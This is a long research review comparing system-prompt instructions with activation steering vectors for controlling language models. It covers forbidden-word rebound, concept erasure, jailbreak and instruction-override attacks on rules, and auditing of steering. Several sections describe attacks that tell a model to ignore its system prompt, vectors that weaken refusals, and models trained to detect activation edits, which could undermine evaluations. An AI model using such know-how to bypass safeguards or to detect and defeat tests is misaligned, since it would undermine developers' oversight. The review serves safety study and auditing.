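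Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's researchers counted a concept as present if it was the top word at any layer and any copied token, so a single brief appearance was enough, but it would hardly change an average. The studies also used different models. A reader's comment on *Measuring activation control in LLMs* raises the possibility that a model represents "avoid bread" along a different direction from "bread", in which case measuring along the ordinary "bread" direction would miss it.

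### Can a ban make the forbidden word more likely?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for such a rebound in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their benchmark, ReboundBench, has about 5,000 prompts. Each gives a topic, forbids a word and then adds up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. The text is either on-topic material that avoids the word, grammatical filler, or repetition of what came before. They define the rebound in bits as

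rebound = log₂ p(word after this text) − log₂ p(word after the longest texts)

A rebound of 3 bits means that the forbidden word is eight times as likely as it is after the longest distractors.

The rebound appeared immediately after the ban. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little or no rebound, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of distractor lengths. Mann and colleagues report that on-topic text caused the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest, but this order did not hold for every model. On Qwen3 14B, for example, filler had a larger total effect than on-topic text.

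These results do not show that the ban caused the rebound. Both terms in the formula come from prompts with the ban, at different distances from it. A word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again, with or without "do not" in front of it, and this effect would also fade with distance. Mann and colleagues defined a second score that compares prompts with and without the ban, but their main results use the first. In addition, five of the nine models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

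To trace the rebound inside Llama 3 8B Instruct, they disabled its attention heads one at a time. Typically, 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that suppressed the word most strongly were around layers 8 to 13, and those that promoted it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17. This method can miss heads that matter only in combination, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues found for layers.

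*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) makes the comparison that the rebound formula lacks. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, with and without a ban on that word. The ban raised the word's probability in about 16% of prompts, so bans do sometimes backfire, but most did not in this test. The increase occurred in 27% of cases where the model then used the word and 13% of cases where it did not. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word was an unlikely answer to begin with, and in 44% when it was very likely.

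Rana also located where the ban takes effect. When the model obeyed a ban on a very likely word, the word's probability, estimated from the activations at each layer, still rose until around layer 25 (the last layer is 27). It then fell to 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the ban.

Rana also replaced the activation at the point of answering with the one from the run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers up to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The last two layers could therefore reapply most of the suppression. This looks more like blocking a word from the output than removing a concept, at least for one-word answers in this model.

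### Does the model use the forbidden concept?

A model may need to keep track of a concept in order to avoid it. Anthropic's researchers tested this with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip that could only be to France. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. They then nulled the Jacobian lens direction for "France" in layers 38% to 54% of the way through the model.

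Claude could still name the country about as well as before, but it wrongly answered "France" in the avoidance task about five times as often, averaged over 63 such items. Nulling another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect. Nulling "France" in later layers, 75% to 92% of the way through, made Claude less likely to say it in both tasks.

This is causal evidence that the model uses its internal representation of the concept to avoid it, which the probes could not provide. Combining the prompt with activation editing could therefore backfire, because nulling the concept in the wrong layers may remove what the model needs to follow the instruction. The risk may be smaller when the prompt names the forbidden concept, since the model can then read the name from the prompt instead of inferring it.

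Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found a similar dependence in longer texts. They gave a model a question and its answer and asked it to write the reasoning that connects them. To measure how much the writing depended on the answer, they compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in the prompt:

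dependence = average of [uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer]

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words its reasoning shared with the answer but increased this dependence. However, the model could not have ignored the answer, because its reasoning still had to arrive at it. A model told to avoid an irrelevant topic does not need to reason about that topic.

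### How complete is nulling?

Removing one direction from a model's activations may leave the concept readable from others. An older erasure method repeatedly trains a probe to detect the concept and removes the direction the probe finds. According to *LEACE* (2023), this method often has to remove several dozen dimensions before linear probes can no longer read the concept.

LEACE blocks all linear probes while changing activations as little as possible, but nonlinear probes may still detect the concept. Suppose that after an edit, activations with the concept are −2 or 2 along some axis, equally often, and activations without it are −1 or 1, equally often. Both groups average zero and no single cut-off separates them, but squaring the values does, giving 4 for one group and 1 for the other. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a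 curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they might be able to use such a difference.

Newer methods also target nonlinear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its method on biographies, where always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. After the edit, three types of nonlinear probe identified gender correctly 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, and could still identify the person's profession about 73% to 75% of the time. The paper used several types because one may miss information that another detects. Stronger erasure can mean deleting more of the activation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

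These tests check whether a probe can read the concept after the edit. In a running model, later layers can also rebuild the concept. *LEACE* notes that an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so edits fitted separately to each layer may fail when applied together. It therefore fits them in order, each on activations already changed by the earlier edits.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, can restore a concept after it is removed. Removing one concept's direction during only the second pass changed none of 42 answers, because later passes restored the concept. Removing ten directions during that pass changed 36 of the 42. The larger edit may also have caused more general damage, but the result shows that if removing a concept leaves the answer unchanged, this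 does not prove the concept was unimportant at that point.

Behaviour can also survive an edit without the model rebuilding what was removed. When later parts of a model seem to compensate for a removed part, researchers call it self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some self-repair is passive. If one component pushes toward an answer and another pushes back in proportion, removing the first also removes the resistance, so the answer changes less than expected. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task.

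The opposite problem is removing too much. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. If the directions of two features have a cosine of ρ, nulling one leaves this share of the other's squared length:

share left = 1 − ρ²

Nulling feature B leaves 99% of feature A when the cosine between them is 0.1, but nothing when it is −1 and the two point in exactly opposite directions. In networks with opposite features, nulling B made it undetectable in the output but more than doubled the error for A.

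Samanta and colleagues also trained the model to suppress its output for B without changing its internal activations. This did not affect A, but it only hid B. Restoring a single number in the output layer raised the probability of ranking an input with B above one without it from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is chance. This resembles a prompt ban that affects only the output, although the suppression here came from training.

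### Both routes in a game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared both routes on the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any word from a list of related ones. Gemma 3 4B played with 194 Italian cards. For the activation route, the researchers found the SAE feature most active on each forbidden word, averaged those features' directions, and steered away from the average at one layer. The game prompt for this route didn't mention the forbidden words.

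| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% |
| SAE edit | 55.7% |
| Prompt listing the forbidden words | 91.2% |
| Blocking the forbidden words at the output | 98.5% |

The model still avoided the words when the prompt named them. The SAE edit may have done worse because it used only one feature per word at one layer, so the result does not show how well a more complete edit would work.

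A judge model's ten most likely guesses included the target for 21.1% of the descriptions written under the SAE edit, compared with 11.3% of the prompted descriptions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the edit preserves useful associations. But 44% of the descriptions written under the edit broke the rules, and using forbidden words makes the target easier to guess. Comparing only the descriptions that followed the rules would separate the two explanations.

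## Which route holds up better under attack, in long conversations and on new inputs?

In direct tests, activation edits resist hostile user messages better than system prompts do, but they often damage the model's other abilities more and can accidentally weaken its refusals. Over a 20-turn conversation, instructions lose some of their effect and ordinary steering vectors lose most of theirs, although one newer kind of vector lasted slightly better than an instruction.

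### How RePS trains a vector to add or suppress a concept

The clearest test against hostile users comes from Wu and colleagues' paper on RePS, the trained vectors that came close to prompting on AxBench. Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary reply y and a reply yᶜ that brings in the concept. Training adjusts the vector v so that yᶜ becomes more likely than y when the model runs with the vector added, and y becomes more likely than yᶜ when it runs with the direction nulled:

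Δ⁺ = β⁺ · log p₊(yᶜ) / |yᶜ| − log p₊(y) / |y|

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · log p₋(y) / |y| − log p₋(yᶜ) / |yᶜ|

loss = −average of [log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)]

Here p₊ is the probability of a reply y with the vector added, p₋ is its probability with the direction nulled, |y| is the number of tokens in y, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by length keeps a reply from scoring higher just because it is short.

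The weight β⁺ is the unedited model's log-probability for y minus its log-probability for yᶜ, with a minimum of 1. If yᶜ answers a programming question by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, the unedited model is very unlikely to produce it, so β⁺ is large and training pushes harder toward yᶜ. β⁻ is usually 1. An earlier objective, BiPO, kept the edited model close to its normal behaviour, which works against learning such unusual behaviours. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, vectors trained with BiPO scored 0.217 on AxBench, compared with 0.892 for RePS.

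The nulling step in this training removes the component along v only where it is positive, unlike ordinary nulling. In the suppression tests, Wu and colleagues instead added the trained vector with a negative strength.

### Users who tell the model to ignore its rules

The first suppression test used requests rewritten to invite a concept the model was supposed to avoid. The second used 20 rules that a script can check, and the user told the model not to follow its system prompt. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine avoidance, relevance and fluency, so they do not show whether the concept is still present in the activations.

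| Test | Method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request invites the concept | System prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Request invites the concept | RePS vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| User attacks the rule | System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| User attacks the rule | System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| User attacks the rule | RePS vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

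Without an attack, the system prompt suppressed concepts better. Under attack, the vector scored at least twice as high as either prompt.

Wu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models, and suggest that models better at following instructions also follow hostile ones more readily. But the vector's score also fell with model size, so the 27B model may have been harder to control in general. The researchers also placed the system prompt directly before the user's instruction. A model trained to prioritize developers' instructions over users' might resist the attack better.

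The attack is also better suited to defeating a prompt than a vector, because it tells the model to disregard its system prompt, which does nothing to a vector. An attacker who knew about the vector could search for text that cancels it, much as Akar searched for text that imitates one. A fairer comparison would use attacks designed for each route.

The system prompt did better against a different attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of replies that break the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, a system prompt placed before the user's message became much less effective than the vector as the number of examples grew. A system prompt placed after the message did about as well as the vector, perhaps because the examples no longer stood between the instruction and the reply. But the model was prone to reveal the text of a prompt in that position, and the table shows that moving the prompt there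 also made the direct attack more effective.

### Turning a safety prompt into a vector

RePS learns its vectors from example replies, so the test says little about directions that interpretability research has found. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used SAE features. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), compares each feature on safe and unsafe answers to the same questions. It keeps the features that are both more active and more often active on the safe answers, then adds up their directions:

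v = b + Σ Δaⱼ dⱼ

Δaⱼ is the difference in the average activity of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and b is the SAE's constant term.

They tested the defences on 48 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with accuracy on grade-school maths problems as a check for side effects.

| Method | Attacks resisted | Maths accuracy |
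|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Hand-written safety prompt | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Automatically written prompt | 75.6% | 75.7% |
| Difference of means | 91.5% | 75.2% |
| STA | 95.8% | 71.7% |

The ordinary difference-of-means vector gave most of the protection and barely lowered maths accuracy. STA resisted another 4.3% of the attacks but lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points.

Neither prompt was a strong baseline. One was a hand-written, general reminder to be responsible, and the other came from AxBench's template for bringing a concept into replies, which wasn't designed as a defence. Wang and colleagues tried each prompt in several positions and reported the best result, but better wording might have narrowed the gap.

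Researchers compared two prompts with vectors made from those same prompts, so that the result wouldn't depend on the choice of prompt. To make each vector, they ran the model on the prompt followed by a space, and on the space alone, and took the difference between the activations at the space. The vectors resisted attacks significantly better than the prompts they came from.

Converting a prompt into a vector may also strengthen its effect. The vector takes the prompt's effect at one token and applies it at others, while Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt barely changes the activations of many tokens. The vector's advantage could come from this extra strength rather than from a more robust kind of influence.

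Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention. Earlier research suggests that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful part of a request. The model's attention to the harmful question was higher, and varied less across attacks, with the vector than with the prompt. This fits the result, but they did not test whether changing attention alone would restore the refusals.

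Steering changed the model's resistance to attacks over a wider range than prompting did. With up to 16 safe or unsafe examples in the prompt, the model resisted between 58.8% and 83.4% of attacks. With steering strengths from −10 to 10, it resisted between 16.6% and 100%. But some of the perfect scores occurred because steering had damaged the model's output. Below a strength of −8, where steering should have made the model less safe, it resisted every attack because it only repeated harmless tokens. Above 5, it also resisted every attack, but its fluency dropped sharply.

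### Editing only a few tokens of the prompt

An edit that acts on every token is hard for a user to override, but it also interferes with every step of the model's computation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether editing only a few prompt tokens is a better compromise. The best version edits the first two and last two prompt tokens, and affects the reply only through attention to them. Training sets the edit's strength along with its direction, so developers don't have to search for a good strength afterwards.

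These prompt-only vectors work well when nobody attacks them. With the RePS objective, they scored 1.102 on AxBench concepts with Qwen 2.5 32B, slightly above prompting at 1.060. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored higher, at 1.075 to the vectors' 0.905.

In the attack, GPT-4o-mini added instructions to the user's request, telling the model to keep the concept out of its reply. This is a fairer test than telling a model to ignore its system prompt, because the added instructions conflict with the developer's aim whether the developer uses prompting or activation editing. Prompting was the least resistant to the attack, and full-strength vectors applied to every token were the most resistant.

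However, the model did very badly on maths when steered with those vectors. The next table shows its accuracy on grade-school problems when it was also supposed to bring in an unrelated concept. Both kinds of vector were trained with the RePS objective.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
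| Vector on every token | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

Weakening the every-token vectors to 80% or 50% strength did not remove the trade-off between resistance and accuracy. Prompt-only vectors balanced the two better, although a prompt without vectors preserved accuracy best.

The damage evidently depends on the vector as well as on how many tokens it acts on, since Wang and colleagues' safety vectors reduce maths accuracy only slightly. Bao and colleagues' vectors push the model to write about something irrelevant to a maths solution, and safe behaviour doesn't require the model to go off topic.

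### Accidental changes to refusal

A vector meant for something other than safety can still change how a model responds to attacks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built ordinary difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and hallucination, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, with and without two simple attack templates.

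Without an attack template, the vectors typically changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, some vectors raised it by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, perhaps because it makes the model more compliant. Other effects were harder to guess from the trait's name. For instance, steering toward coordination with other AI systems made attacks less successful.

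The researchers traced the pattern to the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Attacks were more successful with vectors that pointed partly against this direction and less successful with vectors that pointed partly along it. For one attack template, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on every model except the smallest.

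The relationship was also steeper in larger models. On Qwen 2.5 32B, lowering a vector's cosine by 0.1 was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 points on Llama 2 7B. Differences in vector length may explain some of this gap, because a unit of strength is a larger edit when the vector is longer.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the activations. In the models larger than 3B parameters, this reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only about 15% to 25%. So although the overlap predicts the damage well, it accounts for only part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

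The edits also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A vector aligned with refusal sharply increased these refusals, while one pointing against refusal reduced them. A developer who subtracts a sycophancy vector to get more honest feedback should therefore check whether the model has also started refusing reasonable questions. An instruction to be less agreeable might have the same side effect, but the audit tested only edits.

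### Can a model notice an edit and resist it?

Unlike a prompt instruction, an activation edit leaves no trace in the text, but a model that could detect the edit internally might also be able to counteract it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it stood for. The training data included random vectors, unedited runs and prompts that suggested the wrong concept, so the models could not succeed by always reporting an edit or by trusting the prompt.

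They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Separately, they added vectors that pushed the models toward a specific wrong answer to factual questions. The table shows both results for the five models given both tests.

| Model | Edits detected, before → after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
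| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

Before training, the models almost never noticed an edit to their activations. Afterwards, the best one detected nearly all edits and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported an edit on unedited runs. But all five also became easier to steer toward the wrong answer.

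Part of this increase comes from how the test counts success. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, so they did not count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent under the same edits and gave the wrong answer.

The fine-tuning also weakened safety more generally. Without any edit, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. Under an edit that encouraged compliance, the gap between the two models was 32 to 36 percentage points, so most of that gap probably existed without the edit. Fine-tuning the same models on an unrelated task would show how much of the loss in safety comes from learning to detect edits.

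The detector also recognised vectors made by other methods when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but almost never otherwise. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the edit gradually turned the changes caused by different concepts toward one shared direction, which the model used for its report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that this signal leads to the report but does not cancel the edit.

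For now, developers have little reason to expect an ordinary model to resist a steering vector because it has noticed it. The results matter more for safety tests that edit activations to make a model treat the test as real use, since a model that can detect the edit could still tell that someone is testing it.

### Why edits build up in a long reply

A model stores a key and a value for each earlier token in each layer, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The key determines how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information that later tokens copy from it. Editing a token's activation also changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it, and these stay in the cache.

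When an activation edit is applied to every token of the model's replies, each new token receives it both directly and through what it copies from earlier tokens. Suppose an edit adds 4 along a direction, and each of the next two layers adds half of the average component it finds in earlier tokens. The first token of the first reply has only unedited tokens before it, so its component stays at 4. Late in a conversation, nearly all the earlier tokens carry the edit, so the component rises to about 6 (4 + 2) after one layer and about 9 (6 + 3) after the next. In this example, a strength that was right for the first reply has more than twice the effect later in the conversation.

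If the edit acts at one layer, the number of layers above it limits this build-up, because the layers below never receive the edited activations. But the lower layers do process the words of the reply, so once a reply is full of the concept or has started repeating itself, its text makes the model even more likely to continue that way.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes editing the cache instead. After the model processes the prompt as usual, the developer changes the stored keys and values of one token. Later tokens can still attend to the edited token, but the developer makes no further edits to the cache. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors work in much the same way.

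A single edit has the opposite weakness, because it makes up less of the context as the text grows. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors had lower steering scores than vectors applied to every token on both Gemma models (0.58 against 0.75 on the 9B model). On Qwen 2.5 32B, the prompt-only vectors scored higher (1.08 against 0.90). Prompting beat both kinds of vector on all three models, with scores from 1.03 to 1.47.

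Another solution is to edit only occasionally. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt, but only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of the tokens. On 120 maths questions with up to 6,144 tokens per answer, this removed 99% of the detected doubt, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. The edited states in the cache changed later tokens very little. This shows that build-up is avoidable, though it doesn't test long conversations, since most of the questions were grade-school problems.

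### Twenty turns of conversation

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared both routes over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B. The first turn was an ordinary AxBench instruction, and the other 19 were fixed follow-up questions that made sense only in light of earlier replies. Each vector kept the settings chosen on the first turn. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and contained the concept.

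| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| CCS vector | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but lost the concept, probably because the instruction became a smaller and smaller part of the text the model could attend to. The difference-of-means vector instead sent the model into repetition loops. But it was already failing on most first replies, so its decline is weak evidence about vectors that start out working well.

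Xenos and colleagues' CCS vector did better than the system prompt by the end of the conversations, and the share of its replies containing the concept rose from 95% to 98%. But this measure does not account for whether a reply answered the question. AxBench's usual score does, and on single replies prompting beat CCS on all three models tested, for example by 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma 2 9B. The conversations also covered only five concepts. A developer could probably slow the fading of the prompt's effect by repeating the instruction every few turns, which the comparison did not test.

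### Training data and tasks that differ from use

A vector can also fail on new inputs because it contains more than the concept, such as a topic that most of the example texts share. CCS is meant to remove this extra part. It starts with the difference between the concept's average activation and the average over many concepts, then keeps only the part in directions where the target's activations spread out more than those of other concepts. To find these directions, it computes

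A = S(target) − r · average of S(other concepts)

S measures how far a concept's activations spread from the overall average in each direction, and r sets how heavily to penalise spread that other concepts share. CCS keeps the leading eigenvectors of A, the directions for which A is largest.

Suppose the initial difference is (3, 4), with the concept along the first axis and the topic along the second. The texts for every concept vary in topic, so A is small along the second axis. If CCS drops that axis, the vector becomes (3, 0).

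Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The vector without the projection then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.071 and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score with balanced topics. A prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be built from examples, although a feature label can also bring in an unrelated topic.

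The task can change as well as the topic. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat, while developers increasingly use models as agents that call tools. As the title suggests, a vector tuned for chat can still have an effect in an agent, but the effect is not necessarily the same size. A developer who moves a vector from a chatbot to an agent should therefore retune its strength on the agent's own tasks.

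## Which route is easier to audit?

The purpose of an instruction is easier to check, because anyone can read it. An activation edit is easier to record and repeat exactly. Neither the wording of an instruction nor the numbers in a vector reveal side effects, so an auditor has to test for those with either route. A full audit has to answer four questions:

1. Intention: what did the developer want to change?
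2. Application: what exactly did the developer add to the prompt or the activations?
3. Mechanism: what did this do inside the model?
4. Side effects: what else did it change?

### One sycophancy reduction, audited twice

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. The developer could add "Do not tell users what they want to hear. If you disagree, say so" to the system prompt, or subtract a difference-of-means sycophancy vector from the activations at one layer. The table lists what an auditor would need in each case.

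| Question | Instruction | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The sentence, and the finding behind it | A statement of purpose, and the example texts used to build the vector |
| Application | The full prompt, the sentence's position in it, and the model version | The vector, its strength, the layer, the tokens it acts on, and the exact model weights |
| Mechanism | Activations with and without the sentence, and a mediation test | Activations in later layers, and a comparison with other vectors that disturb the model equally |
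| Side effects | Tests on users who are right, harmful requests and unrelated tasks | The same tests, plus a check that the text is still coherent |

The sentence shows only roughly what the developer intended. "What they want to hear" could mean compliments, agreement or reassurance, and the developer may have had just one of these in mind. But an auditor can't infer any intention from the vector alone. The auditor can read the example texts it was computed from, which are the best evidence of its purpose. Natural language autoencoders can describe activations in words, but they often get the details wrong. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a vector can also have a harmful effect that its supplier does not declare and that recomputing the vector would not reveal.

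A vector's application is easier to audit than a prompt's. Anyone who has the model and the items in the table can make the same edit, and the change at the chosen layer will be the same size in every conversation. However, the log has to identify the exact weights. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, computed a separate vector for each model because the same pairs of prompts produced different activation differences when the weights differed.

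An auditor can copy the sentence just as exactly, but would have to measure its effect on the activations separately for each conversation.

An outside auditor, however, may find the sentence easier to audit, because testing it takes only a text interface, while testing the vector requires the company's cooperation. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Weights to Activations* that steering can complicate accountability because developers can apply it while the model runs, without changing its weights. An auditor who inspected only the weights would find no trace of the edit or of a hidden system prompt.

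### Different vectors for the same behaviour

A log that contains only the label "sycophancy vector" would not identify the edit, because different ways of building a vector for the same behaviour can give very different directions. Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero.

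Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat using seven prompt templates. The templates differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour from different templates had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet their average effects were similar, and no template was clearly better than the others.

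Part of the variation comes from where the researcher reads the activations. If the prompt already contains the answer, the model is processing that answer and preparing what comes next; otherwise, it is still preparing the answer. Vectors from the two cases therefore differ even when they concern the same behaviour.

Similar average effects can also hide different effects on individual questions. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one template was usually easy to steer with the others, but the templates agreed much less on individual questions, and for some pairs the agreement was negative. With every template, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions. An auditor therefore can't approve a new sycophancy vector just because an older one passed, even if both have the same average effect.

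When the template stays the same, the direction is much more stable. For most behaviours, vectors built from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector built from 500. That figure slightly overstates the stability because Braun drew the smaller sets from the same 500 pairs. Still, an auditor who knows the template and the token position can check whether a vector roughly matches its description.

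### Can behaviour identify a vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can single out one vector as the right one. For a small edit, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then v and v + n produce the same change:

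J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the cosine similarity between these vectors is only about 0.2. An auditor who sees only the outputs can't tell which vector the developer added.

The argument holds only if such a vector n exists. A model has far more possible next tokens than numbers in an activation, so under the Jacobian every direction could in principle affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have very little effect. They note that they did not check whether the inactive directions they estimated from activations are the ones with little or no effect under the Jacobian.

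They tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, both below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the measured trait differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

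These results are weaker than they look because the random vectors may have been too small to matter. They had length one, while the steering vectors were plain averages that might be much longer. In another test, the random vectors were as long as the steering vector, and adding one changed the model's output scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The outputs were far from identical, even if the classifiers rated the texts equally formal or polite.

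Another weakness of the comparison between the two methods of building vectors is that the results give only the difference between the vectors' effects, not how far either vector moved the trait from its unsteered level. Two vectors that both do very little would also appear equivalent.

A vector that produces the right behaviour is not necessarily the model's own representation of the concept. Prompts have the same problem, since many different sentences can produce similar replies. Auditors also have a reason to test on many prompts because of the null-space argument. The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so a part of the vector that has no effect on the test prompts may have one on others.

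### An audit of an anti-sycophancy vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran an audit similar to the one in the worked case. They built a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy for layer 28 of Qwen3 14B and compared it with 960 other directions. A third of these were random, and another third were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. They built the rest the same way as the vector, except that they gave each example pair's difference a random sign before averaging.

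Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers scaled every direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount on neutral prompts. They did this without looking at the sycophancy results. The table groups the other directions by their cosine with the vector and shows their effect as a share of the vector's own.

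| Average cosine with the vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The vector had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions, which is the usual evidence that a steering vector is specific to its concept. But a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the vector produced nearly three quarters of its effect, so this comparison does not show that the vector is the only direction that works, or even that it is unusual among directions that partly resemble it. The sign matters, since reversing the vector produced an almost equal and opposite effect. Luo and colleagues measured these effects for one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the groups in the table mix directions made in different ways.

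The vector did not pass the comparison with the sign-reversed directions. Four of those 320 directions had a larger effect, which gave a p-value of 0.016, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the vector, so they closely resembled it. This can happen when the differences between example pairs lie mostly along one line, because the average stays close to that line even after some of the signs are reversed. An auditor who uses such a comparison should report how closely the comparison vectors resemble the original.

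A second test checked for the side effect that matters most in the worked case, which is opposing users who are right. For each of 64 science facts, Luo and colleagues wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and a matching one in which the user was right. They tested vectors in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek V2 Lite and measured each model's preference for the correct answer in two ways. In all four combinations of model and measure, the vector increased this preference when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it reduced the preference when the user was right, as it would if it simply made the model oppose users. An auditor who tested only prompts with mistaken users would have missed this reduction.

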